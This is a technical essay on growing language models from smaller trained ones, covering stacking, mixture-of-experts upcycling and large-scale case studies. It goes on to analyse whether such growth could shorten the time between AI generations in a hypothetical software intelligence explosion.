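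Some of the rising trend comes from how compute is counted, because the source model's share of the total shrinks as the final model gets larger. But when growth happens 80 per cent of the way through training, the speedup can never exceed 5 times. The advantage has to level off at any fixed growth time if the final loss is no better than the baseline's. Bu instead describes his results as a better exponent in the scaling law, which would imply an advantage that increases without limit. Liew and Kato always compare models at a fixed growth factor and exclude the source's compute, so their accounting does not produce a similar rise.

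Bu may have been able to exceed Mallik and colleagues' upper factor because he added depth rather than width. His 7-billion-parameter model has about 47 times as many parameters as its source. In a widened network, the inherited weights can dominate the new ones. When Bu's source has no layers, the new blocks are entirely random, so less old structure interferes with them. Du and colleagues' comparison of operators also favors depth, since adding depth sped up training and adding width did not.

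Liew and Kato found the effect of an overtrained source in both stacking and widening, so the direction of growth does not explain it. A more likely explanation is what the source contains. Stacking copies blocks that have already trained for a long time. A source without blocks has none to overtrain, so random blocks added to it might learn as readily as those in a baseline trained from scratch. No one has tested this directly by varying the training of such a source while keeping the later training fixed.

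The remaining disagreement is about very long runs. Suppose a developer trains a 2-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, or 1,000 per parameter. If Bu's pattern holds, the developer could still save almost 80 per cent of the compute by training a source with no blocks for the first 1.6 trillion tokens. But the blocks would then have to learn in 400 billion tokens what the baseline's blocks learn in 2 trillion. Bu's scaling experiments stop at 100 tokens per parameter and repeat a small dataset, so they provide little evidence that this would work.

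## Mixtures of experts and other large models built by growth

A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so enlarging it increases the compute needed for each later training step. A mixture of experts uses only a few of its experts for each token. Converting a trained dense model into a mixture of experts, which is called upcycling, can therefore multiply its parameters by six while less than doubling the compute per token.

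### From one feed-forward part to several experts

Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Upcycling*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. Copy the embedding, attention, normalization and output weights unchanged.
2. In some or all blocks, replace the feed-forward part with several experts, each an exact copy of it.
3. Give each of these blocks a router, a small matrix of random weights that scores every expert for each token.
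4. Continue training all the weights.

In the most common design, each token goes to the k experts with the highest scores. The router turns these scores into shares that add up to 1, and the block outputs the weighted sum

y = sum over the chosen experts i of share(i) × expert(i)(x)

Suppose the router picks two of eight experts, with scores of 2 and 1. The usual formula turns these scores into shares of 0.73 and 0.27. The experts are still identical, so if one outputs 5, both do, and their weighted sum is 0.73 × 5 + 0.27 × 5 = 5. This kind of upcycling is therefore function-preserving, whichever experts the router picks. Komatsuzaki and colleagues mostly used a different design, in which the experts choose the tokens. Some tokens then go to several experts and others to none, so the model gets worse at first.

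Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, give parameter counts for a typical case. In each block of their dense models, attention has about 4 × width² parameters and the feed-forward part has 12 × width². With eight experts, two of them active for each token, the counts in units of width² are

dense block: 4 + 12 = 16

mixture, all parameters: 4 + 8 × 12 = 100

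mixture, parameters active per token: 4 + 2 × 12 = 28

The growth factor is 6.25, but each token takes only 1.75 times as much compute.

Komatsuzaki and colleagues upcycled T5 language models and image transformers, usually giving half of the blocks 32 experts each. Two upcycled T5 models beat their dense counterparts by 1.5 to 2 points on SuperGLUE after extra training equal to about half of the dense models' original training. Raising an image transformer's accuracy by one percentage point took 13 per cent more training time with upcycling and 58 per cent more without it. The team also made a T5 model deeper by repeating its layers until it ran about as slowly as the upcycled version. The deeper model soon outperformed the original but remained worse than the upcycled one.

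### Why identical experts learn slowly

Copied experts can become different without added noise because the router sends them different tokens, but they separate slowly. While the experts are identical, changing the shares in the example from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.5 and 0.5 still gives an output of 5, so the prediction loss gives the router no gradient. At first, the router can learn only from an extra loss term that developers usually add to spread tokens evenly among the experts.

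The experts also start with weights from a dense model that already handles every kind of token well. Liew and colleagues suggest that this makes it harder for the experts to specialize, especially if the dense model was trained for a long time.

*Drop-Upcycling* (Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by replacing part of each copy with random weights. In the paper's models, each inner unit of the feed-forward part has incoming weights in two matrices and outgoing weights in a third. For each expert separately, the method randomly picks a share r of the inner units and replaces all their weights with random numbers that have the same mean and standard deviation as the weights they replace. Using the same units in all three matrices matters because otherwise many units would have a mix of trained and random weights.

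Each expert keeps a share 1 − r of the original units, and any two experts have about (1 − r)² of them in common, or about a quarter if r is one half. The method no longer preserves the dense model's output, but the experts differ from the beginning.

Nakamura and colleagues trained dense models on 1 trillion tokens, converted them into mixtures with eight experts, and trained those on another 500 billion. They compared their method, Drop-Upcycling, with training from scratch, plain upcycling, and upcycling with noise added to half of the feed-forward weights. They also tried Branch-Train-MiX, which trains copies of the dense model separately on different data (here Japanese, English and code) before combining them as experts. Plain upcycling and Branch-Train-MiX both improved slowly. Drop-Upcycling improved about as fast as training from scratch and stayed ahead throughout.

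Their largest mixture uses 5.9 billion parameters per token and performs about as well as a dense model with 13 billion, with about a quarter of the training compute. This figure appears to exclude the compute used to train the source model. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training the mixture on 500 billion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, or 23 per cent of what a 13-billion-parameter model needs for 1 trillion tokens. Including a source model of roughly 3.5 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, would raise the share to about half. Some of the remaining saving comes from the mixture architecture rather than from growth, since mixtures trained from scratch also tend to be more efficient than dense models.

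### How long upcycled models stay ahead

In Komatsuzaki and colleagues' language experiments, a mixture trained from scratch caught up with the upcycled one after using about 120 per cent of the dense model's training compute. They concluded that upcycling makes sense when the budget for further training is smaller than the dense model's was. According to Liew and colleagues, the team behind the open model OLMoE later found that training from scratch caught up before 100 per cent. Skywork-MoE's developers, by contrast, recommended upcycling for budgets of up to twice the dense model's, having built a large upcycled model themselves.

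Liew and colleagues illustrate the 120 per cent figure with a dense model that is trained on 2 trillion tokens, upcycled, and then trained on another 0.4 trillion. A mixture trained from scratch would need 2.4 trillion tokens to match the upcycled model. Upcycling saves 2 trillion tokens if the dense model already exists. If the developer has to train it first, both routes take 2.4 trillion tokens, and upcycling saves compute only because the dense model uses less per token than the mixture.

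To explain the conflicting results, Liew and colleagues upcycled dense models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters. The loss followed the same kind of law that Liew and Kato later found for dense growth, in which longer training of the source slows later learning. For mixtures with eight experts, two of them active, their fits are

upcycled: loss = 16.3 × D1^(−0.043) × D2^(−0.085 + 0.0008 × ln D1) + 8.53 × N^(−0.112) + 0.165

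from scratch: loss = 32.0 × D^(−0.161) + 7.05 × N^(−0.080) + 0.165

Here N is the dense model's parameter count, D1 and D2 are the tokens before and after upcycling, and D is the total number of tokens used to train a mixture from scratch. The mixture trained from scratch starts further behind but learns much faster, since its exponent on tokens is 0.161 and the upcycled model's is about 0.065.

They derive a practical rule by assuming that the source and the upcycled model train on equally many tokens. Upcycling is then the better choice up to a threshold of roughly

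D* = 4 × (N ÷ 10⁹)^(−0.7 + 0.04 × ln(N ÷ 10⁹)) billion tokens

A mixture of experts trained from scratch on D tokens beats an upcycled one trained on D tokens in each stage once D exceeds a threshold. This threshold is about 25 billion tokens for a dense model with 0.1 billion parameters, 4 billion for one with 1 billion, and about 1 billion for one with 7 billion.

These thresholds are very low, but the rule doesn't fit the usual situation of upcycling a dense model that has already trained for a long time. The table shows the fitted formulas' predictions for one such model, with 1 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of training.

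| Tokens after upcycling, or from scratch | Loss, upcycled | Loss, from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.216 | 2.294 |
| 30 billion | 2.133 | 2.167 |
| 100 billion | 2.049 | 2.051 |
| 300 billion | 1.977 | 1.963 |

Training from scratch catches up after about 100 billion tokens, half as many as the source model was trained on. The two losses stay close for a long time, and the upcycling formula has a typical error of 0.015 on runs it was not fitted to, so the real crossover could easily be anywhere from 50 to 300 billion tokens. This uncertainty could explain much of the disagreement between OLMoE, Skywork-MoE and the original experiments.

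Larger source models also need disproportionately more training after upcycling. For the Llama 2 family, whose models were trained on 2 trillion tokens, Liew and colleagues estimate that the compute-optimal number of further tokens rises with model size to the power 1.8, so doubling the size would require about 3.5 times as many.

If no dense model exists yet, Liew and colleagues find that training either a dense model or a mixture directly is better than training a dense model and upcycling it. So upcycling is useful mainly for models that have already been trained. However, the law describes plain upcycling, and Drop-Upcycling might keep its lead for longer. Komatsuzaki and colleagues also mention a reason to plan for upcycling that is unrelated to compute, which is that a developer unsure whether a mixture is worth the technical trouble can train a dense model first and convert it once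 it stops improving.

### Growing a trained mixture to 70 billion parameters

A mixture of experts can itself be a source model. In *Beyond Sunk Costs*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) took a mixture trained far past the compute-optimal point, doubled its number of layers, and later doubled its number of experts. The accuracy in the table is the average of the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and the mean score on six other tests.

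| Stage | Layers | Experts per layer (active) | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 28 | 96 (6) | 18 billion (2.2 billion) | 600 billion | 58.6 |
| More layers | 56 | 96 (6) | 35 billion (3.5 billion) | 300 billion | 62.0 |
| More experts | 56 | 192 (12) | 69 billion (5.6 billion) | 100 billion | 64.2 |

They added layers by interleaving, which places each copy next to its original, although Du and colleagues had found stacking better. Wang, Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to how long the source had trained. In well-trained models, the average size of the weights tends to increase from the early layers to the late ones. Interleaving keeps this gradual increase, whereas stacking puts a copy of the first layer, which has small weights, directly after the last layer, which has large ones. In a smaller model, interleaving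 began to outperform stacking once the source had trained on about 20 tokens per active parameter. On the large source, interleaving reached an accuracy of 60.1 after 4,000 steps, against 59.1 for stacking. Du and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model grew from a source that had trained on only 10 billion tokens, well below that point, so the two results are compatible.

To add experts, they copied each expert together with its router weights and doubled the number of active experts. A token that had used six experts now uses both copies of each, so the output barely changes. They also added noise to the copies, with a standard deviation 1 per cent of that of the original weights. In a test on a smaller model, the noise raised the final accuracy from 44.5 to 45.5, while filling the new experts with random weights did much worse. Upcycling needs far more disruption than this, which Wang, Ding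 and colleagues attribute to its untrained router. Doubling the number of experts without activating more of them also did worse.

In the main reported comparison, the grown model scored 6.18 points (10.6 per cent) higher than a model trained from scratch with the same extra compute. Estimated by the usual rule, the two later stages took about 9.7 × 10²¹ FLOP and the source model took about 7 × 10²¹. The comparison excludes the source model's compute.

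The baseline's size is also unclear. The detailed results include no 35- or 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, and the baseline's implied score of 58.0 is very close to what the source model scored late in its first 60,000 steps. If the baseline was the same size as the source model, the comparison mixes the benefit of growth with the benefit of more parameters. The grown model also beat the source design by 2.96 points when all the compute was counted, but that comparison has the same problem. A better test would train the 70-billion-parameter model from scratch with the total compute of all three stages, which is enough for about 500 billion tokens.

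They ran such a test at a smaller scale, growing a mixture-of-experts model from 3 to 6 billion parameters by adding layers. With roughly equal total compute, the 6-billion-parameter baseline averaged 45.8 over its last six evaluations. Models grown after 8,000 to 32,000 steps averaged between 47.0 and 47.4, while one grown after 64,000 steps averaged 45.4 because it had little compute left for training at full size. The largest gain was about 1.6 points, and a single model's score often changed by about a point between evaluations.

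When every model got the same extra compute instead, a longer-trained source gave a better result. The baseline scored 38.8, a model grown from the source at 48,000 steps scored 47.2, and one grown at 88,000 steps scored 49.0. But the source itself already scored 43.3 at 48,000 steps and 47.9 at 88,000, so growing the later checkpoint and training it further added only about one point. The later source had begun its learning-rate decay, and Wang, Ding and colleagues suspect that raising the rate again reduced the benefit. They recommend growing a model while its learning rate is still constant.

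### Other large models built by growth

OpenAI used growth to avoid restarting training whenever it changed OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. Its developers changed the network, its inputs and the version of the game more than twenty times over ten months. Each time, they carried over the trained weights in a way that preserved the network's behaviour as far as possible, which they called "surgery". They estimated that starting again after each major change would have taken 40 months in total.

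OpenAI then trained a new network from scratch with the final design. This took two months and about a fifth of the original compute, and the new network won more than 98 per cent of its games against the old one. The result suggests that surgery was more useful for keeping a changing project going than for producing the best final network. It doesn't show that growth wasted the extra compute, because the new network had a settled design from the start.

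DeepMind tested growth in 2021 while developing Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. According to Komatsuzaki and colleagues, the Gopher team recommended repeating layers and found widening less effective. Du and colleagues reached the same conclusion three years later.

Li, Yao and colleagues trained FLM-101B, released in 2023, in a planned progressive run with a stated budget of 100,000 dollars. They trained it at 16 billion parameters for about 245 billion tokens, at 51 billion for 40 billion tokens, and at 101 billion for the last 27 billion. By the 6 FLOP rule, this takes about 72 per cent less compute than training at full size throughout. The saving is similar to Bu's, but there was no full-size run to compare the final loss with.

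Upstage, a Korean company, built SOLAR 10.7B in 2023 by stacking the last 24 of Mistral 7B's 32 layers on its first 24 and training the result further. Leaving out eight layers from each copy makes the join less abrupt, because layer 24 leads into layer 9, whereas stacking two full copies would make layer 32 lead into layer 1. Upstage reported that the version trained to follow instructions beat Mixtral 8x7B, a much larger mixture of experts. This showed that the method could produce a competitive model, but Upstage did not train a 10.7-billion-parameter model from scratch for comparison, so it is unknown how much computation the method saved. Wang, Ding and colleagues say that both SOLAR and FLM-101B came with little technical analysis.

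The largest well-documented case is LongCat-Flash, a mixture of experts with 560 billion parameters that the Chinese company Meituan started by stacking. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), Meituan trained a 14-layer model on tens of billions of tokens, then stacked two copies to make 28 layers. It continued with the same learning-rate schedule and from the same position in the training data, so the model grew early in a single run. Meituan's use of stacking fits Wang, Ding and colleagues' finding, because the 14-layer model had seen far fewer than 20 tokens per active parameter.

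Meituan's evidence for growth comes from a smaller model with 6 billion active parameters, which did better when grown than when trained from random weights. Meituan trained the full model on more than 20 trillion tokens, so using half the layers for the first tens of billions saved well under 1 per cent of the compute. Any larger benefit must have come from faster learning afterwards. In Liew and Kato's experiments, models trained from scratch eventually overtook stacked ones, so much of that benefit may have faded by the end of such a long run.

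### How common growth is, and why it isn't more common

Researchers disagree about how common growth is partly because they count different things. Mallik and colleagues call growth largely absent from production, but they are writing about making dense models larger. Liew and Kato say that developers widely reuse trained models, and they include further training that doesn't change a model's size. Nakamura and colleagues call it standard to start a mixture of experts from a dense model. All three could be right about the practice they describe, though at least one large developer has also used stacking in production, for LongCat-Flash.

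Growth is probably more common than published reports show. Companies that keep their models closed rarely say how they chose the starting weights, so their silence is only weak evidence that they don't use growth. Even developers who publish their weights can be vague about this. Alibaba's report on Qwen2 describes a conversion that may resemble Drop-Upcycling, but too briefly for Nakamura and colleagues to tell whether it was the same method.

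Known uses of growth are also weak evidence of large savings. A developer may grow a model because a checkpoint is available, because the design keeps changing, or because a small test looked promising. None of the large projects described here published a comparison with a model of the final size trained from scratch on the same total compute, which would have required a second full-size training run.

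Mallik and colleagues give three practical reasons why developers avoid growth. Many growth operators need special rules for each part of a network, and these rules may not work with newer designs. Developers also have little guidance on how far they can enlarge a given model before training from scratch becomes better. Finally, the best learning rate and other settings for a grown model may differ from the usual ones, and finding them can use up the compute that growth was meant to save.

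Growth also requires the new model to resemble the old one, but developers often want to change the design between models. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026), for example, describes LongCat-Flash-Lite, a later Meituan model with 68.5 billion parameters. It largely follows LongCat-Flash's architecture, but Meituan trained it from scratch. Almost half of its parameters, 31.4 billion, are in a new kind of embedding that represents short sequences of tokens. LongCat-Flash had no trained weights to copy into those embeddings.

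## Whether growth could shorten the time between an AI model and its successor

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems speed up their own improvement by improving AI software, without more hardware. New algorithms often help only once developers have trained a new model with them, and the largest training runs take months. If every successor had to start from random weights, training time could slow progress even if research were fast. Growing each successor from its predecessor might save some of that time.

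### How much retraining would slow an explosion

In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, Tom Davidson tries to estimate the delay. He measures acceleration by how many times software efficiency must double before the pace of software progress doubles. Leaving out training time, his best guess is five, though he thinks it could be as low as two or higher than ten.

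Suppose a developer spends some months on research and then trains a new model. To double the pace of this cycle, both parts must take half as long. Five software doublings halve the research time. They don't shorten the training run, because the developer uses them to get a more capable model from the same compute. A sixth doubling can halve the run if the developer uses it to train an equally capable model with half the compute. The pace then doubles every six software doublings instead of every five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

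The extra doubling that retraining requires matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If one doubling would have been enough to double the pace of progress, for example, retraining means two are needed.

Davidson also built a spreadsheet model of a company whose AI has just become able to do all AI research. The company's algorithms double in efficiency about every month, roughly ten times the pace of early 2025. The table shows how many months pass before AI capabilities become infinite in the model, although real capabilities would reach some limit first. N is the number of times efficiency must double for the pace of progress to double, before counting retraining.

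| N | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

At N = 3, retraining triples the length of the explosion if the first run took 100 days and doubles it if that run took 30. These increases are much larger than 20 per cent because the spreadsheet starts with very fast software progress and training runs that are still long, whereas the first calculation assumes that developers shorten their runs gradually as progress speeds up. Which assumption is more realistic depends on how suddenly AI takes over the research.

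Part of the delay probably comes from how the spreadsheet divides compute. The version with retraining splits it equally between research and training, while the version without retraining uses all of it for research.

### What the spreadsheet assumes about old training

The AI in Davidson's spreadsheet trains continuously, without ever restarting from random weights. The spreadsheet adds the new training to the 10²⁹ FLOP that went into the original system, giving more weight to training with better algorithms. The 16-month figure therefore already assumes that all earlier training carries over. A growth operator could at best make that assumption true, so subtracting a further saving from the 16 months would be a mistake.

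The spreadsheet's totals also show how quickly the old training loses importance.

| Days after the original system | Effective training so far (FLOP) | Share from the original system |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.6 × 10²⁹ | 63% |
| 100 | 2.5 × 10²⁹ | 40% |
| 200 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 8% |

Davidson's text gives a 100-fold increase after 200 days, but his table gives 13-fold, which fits the compute he assumes. Carrying over the original system's training matters a great deal in the first hundred days. After 60 days, a new network trained from scratch on the same compute would still have less effective training than the original system. After 200 days, better algorithms have made the original training a small part of the total.

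These shares understate how much starting again would slow progress, because without the early improvements the AI would also have discovered later algorithms more slowly. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil, another researcher, made a version of the model in which every new AI starts from scratch, but doesn't give its results.

### The argument for growth

The argument that growth could bring successors sooner has five premises:

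1. Training time holds up the successor.
2. The successor is a larger network, similar enough in design to inherit its predecessor's weights.
3. Compute saved becomes days saved.
4. The saving survives when the predecessor is heavily overtrained.
5. The saving recurs in each generation.

The predecessor is already at work as an AI researcher, so the developer would have trained it anyway and can fairly leave out its training compute when calculating how much growth saves. This favours growth, because the savings are larger when that compute is not counted.

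### Training time within the whole cycle

In early 2025, Davidson estimated that a leading model took about 3 months to train and that leading models came one to two years apart. Suppose a cycle has 300 days of research followed by a 100-day training run. If AI later did the research ten times as fast, the research would take 30 days and the training run would still take 100. The table shows how three possible speedups from growth would change each cycle.

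| Speedup from growth | Training run (days) | Days saved | Cycle with 300 days of research | Cycle with 30 days of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 400 | 130 |
| 1.3 times | 77 | 23 | 377 | 107 |
| 2 times | 50 | 50 | 350 | 80 |
| 5 times | 20 | 80 | 320 | 50 |

Most of the better-controlled savings from growth are equivalent to speedups of roughly 1.2 to 1.6 times, and only Bu's models that start with no layers come close to a speedup of 5 times. A 1.3-times speedup would shorten the slower cycle by 6 per cent and the faster one by 18 per cent. Growth would therefore matter more once AI had sped up the research, if training runs still took 100 days.

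The table also assumes that research stops while the model trains, but in practice researchers keep working. If the ideas for the next model take longer to develop than the current run lasts, a shorter run may not make the next model arrive any sooner.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the prospects for self-improving AI, reports that most research and development compute goes to internal research and producing data rather than to final training runs. If final runs used a third of a developer's compute and growth saved a third of that, the developer would free only a ninth of its compute for other work.

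Growth could speed up experiments too, which was part of Net2Net's original purpose. But many experiments test new designs, which an existing network's weights may not fit.

### Larger successors with compatible designs

In a software intelligence explosion, the hardware stays the same, so each successor may not be larger. Doubling the parameters at the same number of tokens per parameter would turn a 100-day run into a 400-day run on the same chips. A twofold speedup from growth would reduce that to 200 days, and other software improvements would have to provide another twofold speedup to bring it back to 100.

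The software improvements that make a larger model practical to train could also make the old weights unusable. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson expects AI researchers to invent techniques as important as mixtures of experts, and probably some as important as the transformer. A change like mixtures of experts needn't rule out growth, since upcycling turns a dense model into a mixture of experts. But a design that replaced the transformer might have no attention matrices into which the old model's could be copied.

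New techniques would also make some of the predecessor's knowledge less useful. Davidson points out that today's models learn about transformers from a huge amount of human writing and code, but no such material would exist for a technique an AI had just invented. He calls the resulting loss of research ability a "paradigm tax". A successor that inherited its predecessor's weights would understand the old techniques well but still have to learn the new ones.

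### From saved compute to saved days

A developer who saves compute can finish sooner or train a better model in the same time. So far, developers of leading models have not used efficiency gains to shorten their runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year. Yet when it examined 38 large language models released after 2020, it found that training time multiplied by about 1.4 each year. At that rate, if growing a model from a smaller one halved its training run, runs would be back to their original length in about two years.

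Epoch also estimates that runs longer than about 9 months aren't worthwhile, because a run that starts later can use better algorithms and chips. If the trend it measured continued, runs for leading models would reach this limit around 2027. Faster software progress would lower the limit, because a developer mid-run would fall behind the best algorithms sooner. During an explosion, developers would have good reason to shorten their runs whether or not they used growth.

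Growth might also save proportionally less time than compute. In the LiGO experiments, it always reduced running time by less than it reduced FLOP. Most research on growth covers pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI carried weights over during reinforcement learning for its Dota 2 system, but we can't tell from that project how much time growth would save for a language model.

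### Savings over several generations

An AI that does useful research will probably be heavily overtrained, because its developer will run many copies of it and want each one to use little compute. Liew and Kato's results suggest that this overtraining would slow the grown model's later improvement, even if the developer had kept a checkpoint from before the learning rate decayed. It is unclear how much of the saving would remain.

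There is little evidence that the savings from growing a model recur when it is grown again. Du and colleagues got a worse result from stacking a model twice than from stacking it once to the same final size. Wang, Ding and colleagues enlarged a mixture of experts twice and it improved each time, but they didn't compare it with a model of the final size trained from scratch. We know of no test that grew each generation from the finished model before it. Such a test would matter because each generation would inherit weights that had trained for longer than those the previous generation inherited.

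If the premises hold only some of the time, growth could still help in some generations. For example, two successive models with the same basic design could share weights, and the next could start from scratch with a new design. The average speedup over all generations would be smaller than the average for those where growth helped.

### Why a constant saving does not create acceleration

Suppose each generation takes 100 days and growth halves this to 50. Successors now arrive twice as often, but the interval between them still doesn't shrink. If each generation instead took 80 per cent as long as the one before, the whole infinite series would add up to 500 days:

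100 + 80 + 64 + … = 100 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 500

If growth halved every interval in the series, the total would fall from 500 days to 250. The series would end sooner, but growth would not change the rate of acceleration, because each interval would still be 80 per cent of the one before.

The same is true of the equation that many models of an intelligence explosion use. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives it as

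rate of improvement = k × Aʳ

where A is AI capability, k sets the overall speed, and r sets how strongly present capability affects further progress. If r is 1, capability grows exponentially. If r is above 1, it rises towards infinity in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. A saving that speeds up every cycle by 1.3 times multiplies k by 1.3 and leaves r unchanged. It can bring a singularity closer if r is already above 1, but it can't raise r above 1.

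The paper argues that this equation makes singularities look too easy because it leaves out the generation time, which is how long one improvement takes to lead to the next. With a fixed generation time, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each generation improves, though it can still increase faster than any exponential. A singularity requires generation times that rapidly approach zero. Growing models from smaller ones could reduce the shortest practical generation time, which would let acceleration continue for longer, but a fivefold reduction would still leave that minimum above zero.

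Davidson's article on data makes the same argument about delays. If a shortage of data makes every step take 50 per cent longer, each step can still be shorter than the one before. By the same reasoning, shortening every step by a fixed percentage doesn't make each step shorter than the one before.

### The strength of the feedback in 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a more detailed condition. They ask when progress would keep accelerating if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stayed constant. Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. In their basic model, acceleration sustains itself if

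a + b × c > 1

- a is the elasticity of algorithmic improvement with respect to the current efficiency of algorithms.
- b is the elasticity of algorithmic improvement with respect to AI capability.
- c is the elasticity of AI capability with respect to the efficiency of algorithms.

If a is 0.4, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5, the total is 0.8, and progress slows unless outside inputs grow. A growth operator that made training 1.5 times as efficient would raise algorithmic efficiency once, but the total would still be 0.8 unless the operator also changed one of the elasticities.

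Cunningham and colleagues then compare the condition with data, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculate that one more point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent to meet the condition. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 per cent since coding agents arrived. The feedback therefore doesn't seem strong enough yet, though they think it has been getting stronger. Both numbers are very uncertain.

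The leading developers also don't claim to have automated the whole process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, but that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities and employs Cunningham and one of his co-authors, published a note on the paper. The note lists several possible bottlenecks, including training compute, data and experiments, but concludes that a long and rapid acceleration remains possible.

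### Counting the same progress twice

Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. By that definition, a growth operator that saves compute is an algorithmic improvement. Anyone who extrapolates past software progress and then adds a separate speedup for growth risks counting part of the gain twice. The same risk applies to Davidson's software doublings, because one of them could consist of better ways to reuse weights.

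Cunningham and colleagues say that better algorithms reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 9.5 doublings in seven years, or one every nine months. The table converts savings from growth into the same units to show how much growth might add to this ordinary progress.

| Speedup from growth | Software doublings | Equivalent progress at the 2019–2026 pace | At one doubling a month |
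|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.4 | 3 months | 11 days |
| 2 times | 1 | 9 months | 1 month |
| 5 times | 2.3 | 21 months | 10 weeks |

A developer who adopts growth would gain this lead only once. Using growth again in the next generation would keep the lead but wouldn't add to it unless the growth operators improved. In Davidson's first calculation, a twofold speedup would supply the sixth doubling of the pace, but the developer would need another way to halve the training time for the next one.

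The lead would still be valuable to a company in a close race, particularly at the slower pace of progress. But in an explosion as fast as the one in Davidson's spreadsheet, a realistic saving would gain the company only a few weeks.

### Training the same network further

A developer can also build a successor by training the existing network further without enlarging it. The existing weights then fit without a growth operator. Some improvements don't require retraining at all. Davidson lists better prompts, better use of tools and more efficient ways of running a model, and says that such changes might allow a very fast intelligence explosion without training new models from scratch.

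Recent practice seems consistent with this. In an article on data, Davidson credits new techniques such as reinforcement learning with sustaining AI progress in 2025 as the supply of high-quality internet text became a limit. Developers can apply these techniques to a model that has already finished pretraining. In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 only 41 days after Opus 4.7. The short interval could reflect further training of an existing model, but Anthropic could also have trained the two models in parallel. Developers also still commonly train models from scratch, as Microsoft did with seven models it launched in June 2026.

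The loss formula that Mallik and colleagues fitted to models trained from scratch allows a rough comparison between growing a model and training it for longer. The source model in the earlier example has 500 million parameters and was trained on 10 billion tokens. With another 8.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the developer could train it on 28 billion more tokens, or double its size and train it on 14 billion more. If the grown model benefits fully from the source's 10 billion tokens, an assumption that favors growth, the formula predicts nearly the same loss for both: 1.602 for the smaller model and 1.599 for the larger one.

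Growth looks better when the source has already trained for a long time. If the same source had been trained on 1 trillion tokens, the developer could train it on another trillion, or double its size and train it on 500 billion. By the formula, the larger model would be better by about 0.018, because further training does less for a small network that has been trained on so much text. But this estimate applies the formula far beyond the runs it was based on. It also assumes that the larger model keeps the full benefit of the source's training, which is least likely with an overtrained source.

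An automated laboratory would also have to consider the compute needed to run the successor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats total AI labour as the available compute multiplied by how efficiently the AI uses it. If a dense model doubles in size, the same chips can run only about half as many copies at the same speed. The larger model must therefore be good enough to make up for the lost copies, whereas further training at the same size leaves the number of copies unchanged.

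A network's size eventually limits what further training can achieve, and enlarging the network can then remove that limit. A developer could reasonably use both methods, training a model further several times at one size before growing it. The time between successors would then depend mostly on the further training, and growth would only occasionally shorten it.

### Can AI improve itself without understanding its weights?

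Growth also bears on an older doubt about self-improvement, which is that an AI might first have to understand its own weights, as an engineer has to understand a machine before improving it. This would seem a serious obstacle, since people can't yet explain what most of the weights in a large network do.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves made a similar argument about the human brain in 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, human-level AI needs suitable software as well as hardware. Developers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought a detailed understanding unlikely by 2045 because it would require an enormous acceleration in science. *The Complexity Brake*, a blog post that quotes the essay, explains that he and Greaves expected progress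 to slow instead, because scientists need more specialised knowledge the deeper they look into a natural system, an effect the two called the complexity brake.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can use scans to model and simulate systems they don't understand. Growth is a clearer example of copying without understanding, because a computer can copy a network's weights exactly. Neither Net2Net's rule nor stacking uses information about what the copied units detect. After further training, the larger network can outperform the one it came from, even though nobody has interpreted the weights.

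Developers don't need to understand an old network's weights to build a better one. In ordinary training, they already regularly produce models whose weights they can't explain. Growth shows that the same is true when the new network starts from an existing one.

Growth doesn't show that an AI could improve itself without any understanding of how networks work. Copying by itself adds no ability, so any improvement has to come from further training. People also had to understand a good deal about network design to make growth work, including how normalization responds to extra units and why identical copies fail to learn different things. An AI that enlarged itself would need this kind of knowledge, or would have to find working rules by trial and error.

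A weaker form of the complexity brake still applies. Even if no one has to understand the weights, new algorithms may become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ideas. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this has happened in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research. Growth operators don't remove that difficulty, because researchers also have to discover better operators.

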